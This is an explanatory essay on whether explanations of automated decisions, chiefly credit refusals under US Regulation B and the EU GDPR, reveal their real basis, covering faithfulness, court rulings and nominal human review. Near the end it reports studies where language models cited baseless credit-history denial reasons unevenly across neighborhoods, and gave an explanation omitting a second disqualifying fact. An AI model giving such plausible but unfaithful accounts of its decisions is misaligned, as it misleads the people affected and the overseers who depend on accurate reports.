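# Whether explanations of automated decisions reveal or obscure their real basis

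## What counts as the real basis of an automated decision

An automated decision is one that a statistical model makes about a person, or that a human makes about a person based largely on a model's output. Lenders, employers, hospitals and public bodies use such models, and law or custom often requires them to explain the results to the people affected. These explanations are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate step produces them after the model has produced its output. Because that step is separate, an explanation can misstate what drove the decision.

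When a US lender refuses a credit application, it can adapt the letter in *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer credit. In the letter, the lender tells the applicant that a scoring system gave points to the items in the application and that the total was too low. The lender then gives four reasons for the low score "compared with other applicants": insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience and the number of recent inquiries on the credit report.

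Whether "insufficient bank references" is a true reason for refusing an applicant depends on the calculation the lender ran. The applicant may well have few bank references, but the scoring system might give them no weight.

### From inputs to a decision

With a hypothetical scorecard, a lender gives applicants points for five items, adds them up and approves anyone whose total reaches 150.

| Item | This applicant | Average applicant | Shortfall |
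|---|---|---|---|
| Bank references | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Occupation | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Credit experience | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Income | 60 | 55 | none |
| Total | 130 | 175 | |

The model produces only the score, 130. The lender refused the loan because that score was below the pass mark the lender had chosen. If the lender had set the pass mark at 125, the same applicant would have received the loan. So the four reasons in the letter explain the low score but not the pass mark.

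This case illustrates the main kinds of explanation. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the model's output, as the shortfall column does in a simple way. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, this applicant would have reached 150 with average points for bank references. A written rationale gives the reasons in prose, such as "your banking history is too short for a loan of this size". An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its calculation, as anyone can follow the table, so it needs no separate explanation.

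The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the notice rules, allows a lender to identify the main reasons for a credit denial by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants or the average for those who just passed. The two comparisons can produce different main reasons for the same denial.

Many models have no column of points to read off. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, place models on a spectrum from a short decision tree or a linear formula with a few inputs to a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. A common way to explain a model at the opaque end is to build a simpler model that imitates it and report how the simpler one works. The lender wants to predict who repays, the model estimates this, and the explanation approximates the model. Babic and Cohen point out that the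 explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did it would be the model.

The real basis of an automated decision is what the model's output depended on in that case, together with the threshold and anything a human added. It is easy to confuse this with a general fact about borrowers. "People with heavy debts default more often" may be true and still not explain why the model refused a particular person. Under the CFPB's commentary, if a score falls into a gray band and a loan officer then refuses the application on judgment, the stated reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

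### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what the model's output depended on for a particular input, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stress that an explanation can have either property without the other.

If a credit scoring system deducts points for the age of an applicant's car, the CFPB's commentary requires the lender to disclose "age of automobile", even if the applicant doesn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. That reason is faithful, though many readers would find it odd. If a lender counts references from banks but ignores those from finance companies, "insufficient credit references" would seem sensible to most applicants, but it misdescribes the factor. Under the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*,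 the lender can't just tick the closest item on a checklist and must write "insufficient bank references" instead.

The most worrying failure is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge relies on grounds that played no part in the prediction, whereas an odd explanation would at least prompt a question. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that the reader of an explanation wants to understand how the decision was made, not to be persuaded that it was right. A developer who tunes explanations to be convincing therefore works against the reader, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider an ethical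 problem.

Plausibility is also much easier to measure than faithfulness, because researchers can ask people whether an explanation seems plausible. They have to test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that some widely used tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

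Two tests of the same explanation can give opposite results. A loan applicant could have a recent bankruptcy and a very low income, either of which is enough for the model to refuse the loan, and receive a letter that mentions only the bankruptcy. One test keeps the bankruptcy, removes every other factor and checks whether the model still refuses. The explanation passes because the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal. Another test removes only the bankruptcy and checks whether the refusal goes away. The explanation fails because the income is still too low. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a genuine requirement but an incompletely specified one, because someone has to decide what an explanation claims before anyone can test it. An applicant who plans to reapply once the bankruptcy is off the record would want the second test and would want to be told about the income.

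### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Philosophers of action distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which would justify the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with a man who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to be tested explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

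The distinction between moving and justifying reasons also applies to models, although models have no motives. The counterpart of a moving reason is whatever the model's output depended on. A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favor of the decision, whether or not it influenced it. For example, a lender could defend refusing a loan by pointing to the applicant's debts when the model's output depended on something else.

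Babic and colleagues use the distinction to argue that post-hoc methods are supposed to provide the first sort of reason but provide at most the second. Their main example is LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model around a single case. In the example, a complex model refuses Steve a loan. LIME constructs a linear model that would also refuse him, and the lender reports its coefficients as the explanation, perhaps telling him that a higher income would have secured the loan. For another applicant, Stacey, the coefficients would be different, because a linear model can approximate the complex one near a single case but not everywhere. They infer that the coefficients are a rationalization fitted to a known result. They doubt that the coefficients are a good justification either, since a technical approximation does not reliably track anything morally important.

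The geometry proves less than this, because a tangent does describe how the curve behaves near the point where it touches, and Steve doesn't need an explanation that also fits Stacey. If the linear model is accurate for cases near Steve's, it shows something true about what the refusal depended on, though nothing about the original model's internal workings. That accuracy has to be tested case by case. Babic and Cohen make a more damaging point in their earlier article. Whoever sets up LIME must choose how to measure error, how simple the explanation should be and what counts as a nearby case. Mathematics does not fix any of these choices, and different choices can yield different reasons for the same refusal.

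Babic and colleagues argue that institutions should stop promising to give the actual reasons behind an opaque model's decisions and should openly justify those decisions instead. They compare this to an appeals court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and does not try to discover what swayed the judge. They think institutions owe people a justification, and that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Patients trust paracetamol, for example, although nobody fully understands how it works.

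The justification view is reasonable for many purposes, but it does not work well for refusals of credit. The authors concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal, and a bribe is a moving reason. The same is true of discrimination. The sample refusal letter ends with a notice that federal law prohibits creditors from discriminating by race, religion, sex and several other characteristics. A lender that refused someone because of religion has broken that law even if the applicant's debts would have justified a refusal, and no list of good justifications would reveal the violation. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) also disagrees with the justification view, holding that the ability to explain decisions is what ultimately matters. It proposes keeping AI out of roles where it largely replaces the decision-maker and leaves people to check outputs. On this account,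 a human may still be able to explain a decision when an opaque system plays only a supporting role.

### The comparison with human deciders

A common reply is that people do not know their own reasons either. The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 passersby in a store judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. Psychologists call this confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on its everyday forms, describes it as answering a question without access to the answer and without intending to deceive.

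In a less famous experiment from the same article, women read a long file on an applicant for a counseling job. The researchers varied five facts about her, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities, then reported how each fact had affected each rating. Their reports matched the true effects closely for intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlations were -0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed and 0.11 for how flexible she seemed. Outsiders who had never seen the file guessed how such facts would affect such ratings, and for each quality their guesses were just as accurate as the readers' reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups drew on shared beliefs about what usually causes what. They proposed that a person's report should count as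 evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

An explanation of a model's decision should show more than an outsider could guess from the outcome. Someone who had never seen a lender's model could write "income insufficient" on a stack of refusals and often be right. Wang (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that when a language model explains a human choice, its rationale is not yet evidence of what produced the choice if a narrator who knew only the outcome could have written an equally convincing one.

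Researchers dispute how widely the human findings apply. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would go wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics later reanalyzed the job-applicant data and found signs that the readers had some access to the causes of their judgments. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study concerns the psychological causes of a decision, whereas introspection examines the process of deciding.

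The best recent evidence suggests that people understand their own choices better than the stockings study implied. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with a total of 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then stated how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, and participants estimated their weights more accurately than observers who had seen every choice they made. These results are probably compatible with the stockings study, because size and kitchen quality were clearly presented as things to weigh, while the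 position of a pair of stockings on a table was not.

It would be unfair to reject a model because its explanations don't meet a standard of transparency that loan officers never met. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* makes this complaint about some proposals for regulation. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in certain situations.

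The comparison with human decision-makers does not excuse a false explanation of a model, for two reasons. First, Peters, in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons*, observes that people who give a reason often go on to regulate their behavior to fit it. A loan officer who tells one applicant that the income was too low is under some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. A post-hoc explanation puts no such pressure on the model, and readers who assume that it does will trust it too much. Second, a lender can rerun its model with one input changed as often as it likes, which is impossible with a loan officer's past decision. A lender that could run this check but doesn't cannot excuse a false explanation by appealing to human limitations.

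The applicant cannot run that check. How useful the letter's four reasons are to them depends on whether the explanation matches what the model did, who chose it from all the explanations the lender could have sent, and whether it would help anyone notice if the decision was a mistake.

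## What the law requires an explanation to say

An applicant who cannot rerun the lender's model depends on what the law requires the lender to disclose. In the European Union, people can ask how an automated process used their data to reach a result. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons. Both rules require the explanation to be accurate, but neither gives the applicant a reliable way to check it against the model.

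### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions if a contract with the person requires the decision, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in.

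Under Article 15(1)(h), someone who is subject to a decision of this kind can ask the company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which includes a right to an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have.

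These articles are hard to apply to credit scoring because one company often calculates the score and another uses it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to the claimant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its clients made the actual decisions.

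The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The term "decision" was broad enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU was also concerned that protection would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the lender would then have to disclose details of the calculation that it generally did not know, while SCHUFA, which knew them, would not.

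The ruling places the duty to explain the score on SCHUFA, which is able to do so. But the real basis of a refusal also includes the lender's pass mark, which SCHUFA may not know. SCHUFA could therefore explain the score faithfully and still leave OQ unable to tell how far short she fell. The duty also depends on how much weight the lender gives the score. If the lender treats it as one consideration among several, SCHUFA might not have to explain it.

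### The ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU addressed what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet that she was not creditworthy enough.

Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received described her credit standing as very good, which contradicted the decision it was supposed to explain. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR, and the ruling became final. The company supplied nothing further, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, concluded that the company had already done enough, so CK went back to court.

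The Vienna administrative court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

So that CK could verify this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court worried that without a way to check, any company could supply incorrect information, which would make the right useless. It asked the CJEU whether CK must be able to check that the decision "was actually based on the information provided". In this report's terms, it was asking whether the law entitles people to test an explanation for faithfulness.

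The CJEU answered that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must enable her to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision, which she cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. A company must provide an explanation even if its model is complicated, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, which would be a counterfactual explanation.

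The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the legal standard, so a clear, convincing account of a procedure the company did not apply would fail that standard. But the explanation must also be brief, and any short account of a complex model leaves things out. The CJEU set no test for how much a company can omit before its account no longer describes the procedure it applied.

The CJEU also did not adopt the expert's list. It pointed out that CK could already use her general right of access to check whether her personal data were correct, and could obtain the credit profile prepared for the phone operator. If the Vienna court established that the real result differed from the one she had received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

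These remedies help when something already looks wrong. CK had reason to be suspicious because she was refused despite a very good score. If the company had sent her the true, poor score with false reasons for it, nothing would have looked odd. Her data and profile would both have been correct, so neither would have exposed the false reasons.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more. Austrian law supported this argument by generally denying people access to information that would compromise a company's secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data,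 as the expert's list of scores might.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, calls this a first step and notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data. An authority that holds the formula could compare it with the explanation the customer received. The Vienna court had raised this possibility, but the CJEU asks the authority to weigh interests and does not expressly require the comparison.

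### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so human involvement, sometimes merely nominal, may take a decision outside it. The EU's AI Act, a separate law, addresses decisions in which an AI system is part of a wider procedure. Article 86 of the Act requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI*).

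A bank could describe a system's role accurately without knowing how the system works. For example, it could say that a score from an outside company was below the bank's minimum and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal. The applicant would still not know what the score depended on. The bank may have to say more to meet the requirement to explain the "main elements". If so, a bank that buys its scores could have to explain a calculation it has never seen, which is the problem the CJEU identified in the SCHUFA case.

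Douglas argues that a right to an explanation is feasible only with interpretable models, because post-hoc methods approximate a complex model with no guarantee of accuracy. Douglas would have the law limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models and rule out automating decisions that depend on predicting what people will do, such as whether a borrower will default on a car loan.

The CJEU required companies to explain their complex models but did not tell them to stop using those models. A company that relies on post-hoc explanations still has to test them before it can claim to describe the procedure "actually applied".

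### Principal reasons in US credit law

The discrimination notice at the end of the sample refusal letter is based on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress added the duty to give reasons when it amended the Act in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out the detailed rules for the adverse action notice, the statement a lender must give when it refuses credit or worsens its terms. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

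The notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal. Under the CFPB's official comments on Regulation B, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored and must include every one that was a principal reason.

Several other comments bar lenders from giving a convenient reason in place of the real one. A lender cannot give an incomplete application as the reason if it had enough information to decide. If an applicant passed the scoring stage but a loan officer then used their own judgment to refuse the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the scoring system used the same factors. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

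These rules are strict about which factors a lender names, but the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The regulation gives lenders some choice over how to select the reasons and sets no fixed number, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

Failing to say whether a residence was too short or too long may not matter for a simple scorecard, where most applicants would guess correctly that longer is better. It could matter for a more complex model, such as one that marks down both people who have just moved and people who have lived at one address since childhood. Both groups would receive the same accurate phrase, and the second would probably misunderstand it.

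When a lender uses a credit score that it got from someone else, a second US statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Those factors explain the score, and according to the CFPB's comments, listing them does not satisfy the separate duty to explain the refusal. Saying that the lender consulted a credit report is not enough either. If the lender refused the loan because the report showed overdue debts, the notice must cite those debts.

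The hypothetical applicant who scored 130 against a pass mark of 150 would learn different things under the two systems. The table assumes that an EU lender calculates the score itself and refuses the loan automatically.

| Fact about the refusal | US notice | EU explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The factors that lowered the score most | Required | No set format, but the applicant must understand which data the lender used and how |
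| The lender also used income, which helped | Not required | Required |
| More bank references would have raised the score | Not required | Probably required |
| Average points for bank references would have meant approval | Not required | One possible way to meet the duty |
| The full points table | Not required | Not required |

The US notice contains less than a response under Article 15, which the applicant has to request. But the lender has to send the US notice without being asked, even if it only tells the applicant how to obtain the reasons.

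### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The CFPB used to publish guidance on how these duties apply to complex models. In May 2022 it issued a circular, a policy statement for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The ABA Banking Journal reported in *CFPB to lenders* (2022) that the circular said creditors could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A lender could not defend a vague notice by saying that its model was too opaque to explain.

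In September 2023, the CFPB released a second circular, about lenders that explain a decision by picking the nearest item on a checklist of sample reasons. CFPB (2024) is the version in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. According to the circular, if an algorithm refuses someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be a lawful reason to give, even if the lender believes that the profession affects future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods. For the second example, the circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines because of purchases at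 places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The profession example shows how an explanation can be unfaithful without an obvious lie. Projected income may be the lender's honest reason for including profession in the model. But the model used profession itself, and an applicant with excellent earnings prospects would not know that their profession was the problem.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The agency wrote in its notice that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", as quoted by the law firm Venable in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

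The withdrawal had a limited effect on the law because the circulars never imposed legal requirements on lenders. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official comments remain in place. A lender whose model penalized a profession still has a duty to describe that factor accurately, but the regulator no longer warns that writing "insufficient projected income" would probably fail to meet it.

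A rule that the CFPB published on April 22, 2026 made a larger change. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, explains that the rule, in effect since July 21, removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. That test let people challenge a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the policy served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, or deliberately use a neutral factor as a proxy for one. State laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still allow claims about disproportionate effects.

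The new rule did not change the duty to give reasons. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews new rules for Congress, lists the subjects that the rule amends in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), and adverse action notices are not among them. The rule faces two legal challenges. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in May with its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations brought the second, which Rouzer (2026) announced on October 29 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

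### Which purposes need a faithful explanation

Legislators, regulators and courts have said that these duties serve four main purposes: to let people correct errors, contest decisions, learn how to qualify, and detect or deter discrimination. Each purpose depends on faithfulness in a different way.

People can correct some errors without an explanation; in the EU, for example, they can request their personal data and look for mistakes. An explanation helps by showing which entries affected the decision, but an unfaithful one leads people to check the wrong entries. Even a defensible method of choosing reasons can do this. Shanklin and colleagues describe two factors that harm an application only in combination. If the lender divides the harm equally between them, each may rank too low to appear in the notice, although correcting either one would remove all the harm. If one of them is a reporting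 error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to look for it.

People need a faithful explanation most directly when they contest a decision. If a lender says that income was too low when its model relied on the applicant's address, the applicant can send payslips that prove their income is high enough, but this won't change the result. The applicant also can't argue that lenders should not use addresses at all. That argument is about whether the reason justifies the decision, but the applicant has to know the reason to make it.

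An applicant who wants to qualify next time needs an accurate prediction of what will lead to approval more than a full account of the refusal. General advice such as "pay down your debts" might help even if debts played little part in the decision. A true counterfactual would be better because it identifies a particular change that would have led to approval. A list of factors is a weak guide, even if it is faithful, when it omits which way each factor should change and what score is needed to pass. Even an accurate explanation may be useless a few months later if the lender has replaced its model.

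The US duty to explain was originally justified partly as a way to deter discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues quote the legislative history, according to which lenders will be discouraged from discriminating "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". This theory mainly concerns direct discrimination, and it assumes that a lender cannot safely give a false reason. But a lender that refused someone because of religion could write "credit experience", and the applicant would have no way to tell. The duty therefore deters discrimination only if someone with access to the model, such as a regulator or a court, is likely to check the notice against the model.

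The 2026 rule makes this weakness more serious. Under the effects test, a challenger could begin with approval rates and did not need the lender's explanation. Anyone bringing a claim under ECOA now has to show that the lender treated people differently or used a proxy on purpose. An accurate notice that cites "length of residence" cannot reveal whether the lender chose that factor because it predicts repayment or because it tracks national origin.

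## How a required explanation becomes a formality

A company can formally comply with a duty to explain a decision and still tell the person affected almost nothing. It may use a stock phrase, describe its system only in general terms, or have an employee approve the model's output so that the duty seems not to apply. Even a specific and true reason may come too late to be useful, or concern something the person cannot change.

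### Stock phrases

The longest checklist in Regulation B's sample forms offers 23 reasons for refusing credit, such as "no credit file" and "temporary residence", plus a line marked "other". The CFPB tells lenders to add any common reasons that the list lacks, but it also treats proper use of the form as full compliance with the duty to give reasons. That makes the stock wording attractive to a cautious lender, because a reason in the lender's own words would give a regulator more to dispute, even if it might also tell the applicant more.

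The checklist works better for a scorecard with five items, where each item can have its own phrase, than for a large model. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of auto lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand variables, many of them new to credit scoring. If a lender sorted a thousand variables under 23 phrases, each phrase would cover more than 40 on average. "Limited credit experience" could then mean the age of the oldest account, the number of accounts or the absence of a particular kind of loan, and the applicant would not know which.

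*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes how lenders typically produce the reasons in a refusal letter. Software scores how much each variable contributed to the refusal, and the lender converts the top few into standard reasons. The scores may be wrong, and the conversion can lose information even if they are right.

CFPB examiners found that the auto lenders they examined had not validated that their process for selecting the reasons in their notices produced accurate results. The notices may have been correct, but the lenders had no good grounds for believing so. The examiners told them to test their methods, and the lenders responded with new policies and validation reports, which the CFPB was still reviewing when it published its findings in January 2025. The agency did not name the lenders or report how many it examined or how many notices were wrong.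 No public audit seems to compare a large sample of notices with the models behind them.

A familiar phrase can also hide the fact that a reason has no basis. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models that judged mortgage applications and chose standard denial codes. Each model received two versions of the same application, one set in a mostly White neighborhood and one in a minority neighborhood. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history more often for the minority version in 7 of 15 comparisons. For Black neighborhoods in Georgia, the rate was 52.6%, compared with 45.9% for the White version. The model had no credit information of any kind, so every one of these citations was baseless, including those for White neighborhoods. The experiment doesn't show what lenders do, but few applicants would question "credit history" as a reason for refusing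 a mortgage.

Surveys suggest that many people do not understand what lenders tell them, though the data are thin. CNNMoney (2014) reported a survey of 200 lenders by the credit scoring company VantageScore. Only 10% thought their customers understood the coded reasons well, and more than 75% worried that customers didn't understand the notices. These are lenders' impressions, and they are over a decade old. PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions* reports a survey of 2,199 cardholders, in which 63% said they did not clearly understand such decisions. About a third of the cardholders, and nearly 60% of those with poor credit, thought at least one decision in the past three years had been unfair. Many of them had probably never received a refusal notice, so the survey shows general confusion about credit limits more than a failure of the notices. Neither survey's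 figures show what people did with the reasons they received.

### Descriptions that would fit anyone

A company can describe its system accurately without explaining a particular decision. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) gives the example of a lender that says its system is designed to avoid credit risk and rated the application risky, which is true of every application the lender refuses.

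The CFPB's sample letter for credit scoring opens with a description of the points system that a lender could send to anyone, then gives four reasons that apply to one applicant. SCHUFA's reply to OQ amounted to a general description of this kind, with no reasons specific to OQ.

Customers who ask a company for more information may get little. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes a study in which Dexe and colleagues asked seven insurers for "meaningful information". Together, the insurers held 90–95% of the Swedish home insurance market. Three provided nothing about the basic workings of the insurance, and another three responded late without a legitimate reason. The review notes that the researchers relied on the general right of access in Article 15, and that the insurers may not have been setting premiums by automated decision.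 If they weren't, they had no duty to explain the logic of one.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses proposals to publish general descriptions of a system, covering its goals, performance, biases and how well humans oversee it. People could use these descriptions to argue that an institution should not be using the system, but not to show that it had treated them wrongly, because a system that is acceptable overall still makes mistakes in individual cases.

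Even a reason specific to the applicant may be too coarse. Taylor imagines a mortgage applicant who learns that a lack of long-term loan history made the difference. Loan history might matter because it shows that a person uses credit responsibly, or only because it is associated with affluence. The applicant would have a stronger complaint in the second case, but the lender would give the same explanation in both.

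### Human review in name only

Because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, a company has an incentive to involve an employee in each decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what that employee has to do, in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. It argued that the decisions were not solely automated because employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court agreed in 2021. The appeal court overturned that ruling because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was more than symbolic. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic of the decisions. The court also ordered Ola to give drivers meaningful information about the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it used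 in automated decisions.

The court considered what the reviewers contributed, not just whether they existed. That is the right test, but a driver can't apply it because a careful review and a token one look the same from outside. These drivers learned that the review was inadequate only through years of litigation supported by a union. Eight months later, the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment made it harder to use a token review to avoid the rules on automated decisions. It treated a credit score as the decision itself when a lender draws strongly on it, though an applicant still has to find out how strongly the lender did so.

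One measure is how often reviewers depart from the model's output. Companies seldom publish this, and good figures from live decisions are scarce. In the SCHUFA case, the German court found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, and this finding is one of the few pieces of evidence about actual practice.

Experiments show that people reviewing an AI system's answers can rely on them too much or too little. Buijsman describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters given an 85% accurate system did worse overall than those given a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking. In another study, by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and then saw the answer from a system that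 was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, and they were no more accurate overall than people without it.

Reviewers of an accurate model should rarely overrule it, so a low rate of overruling doesn't prove that their review is nominal. Review should be judged by how many of the model's mistakes the reviewers catch. A company could measure this by secretly adding cases with known errors to their queue. Uber could have used such a test to support its claim that the reviews were real.

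### Reasons that lead nowhere

A US lender that refuses credit can tell the applicant how to get the reasons instead of stating them. The CFPB's sample letter for this case gives the applicant 60 days to ask and the lender 30 days from receiving the request to reply. The applicant also has 60 days to order a free copy of the credit report that the lender used, so someone who waits for the reasons first could miss that deadline. The letter names the credit reporting agency but states that the agency "played no part in our decision" and cannot explain the refusal.

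European companies generally have one month to answer a request for personal data. In one set of requests covered by the systematic review of GDPR evidence, 42% of the answers written by a person arrived within 19 days, but 28% took 30 to 59 days. Requesters had to send a reminder to get such an answer in 56% of cases, and more than four reminders in 13%. Disputes take far longer. CK won her first ruling in 2019 and was still trying to get an adequate explanation in 2025, by which time most people would have found another phone contract.

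A prompt and accurate explanation can still be useless if it leaves out another reason for the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. Their assets are over the $100,000 limit, and they also own a suitable home. Either fact rules them out. A language model, given the rules and the application, explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation, but did not mention the home. If the family brought their assets under the limit and reapplied, the housing authority would still refuse them because of the home.

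Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person asks for. When several rules each justify a refusal, the explanation must cite at least one fact from each. A single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others.

The study applied this definition to seven rule systems, three of which covered eligibility for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of the possible refusals that had two or more reasons. In the simplified version of the food assistance rules, 2,176 of 3,108 possible refusals had two or more reasons. These figures count combinations of facts, so they do not show how often real applicants face the problem.

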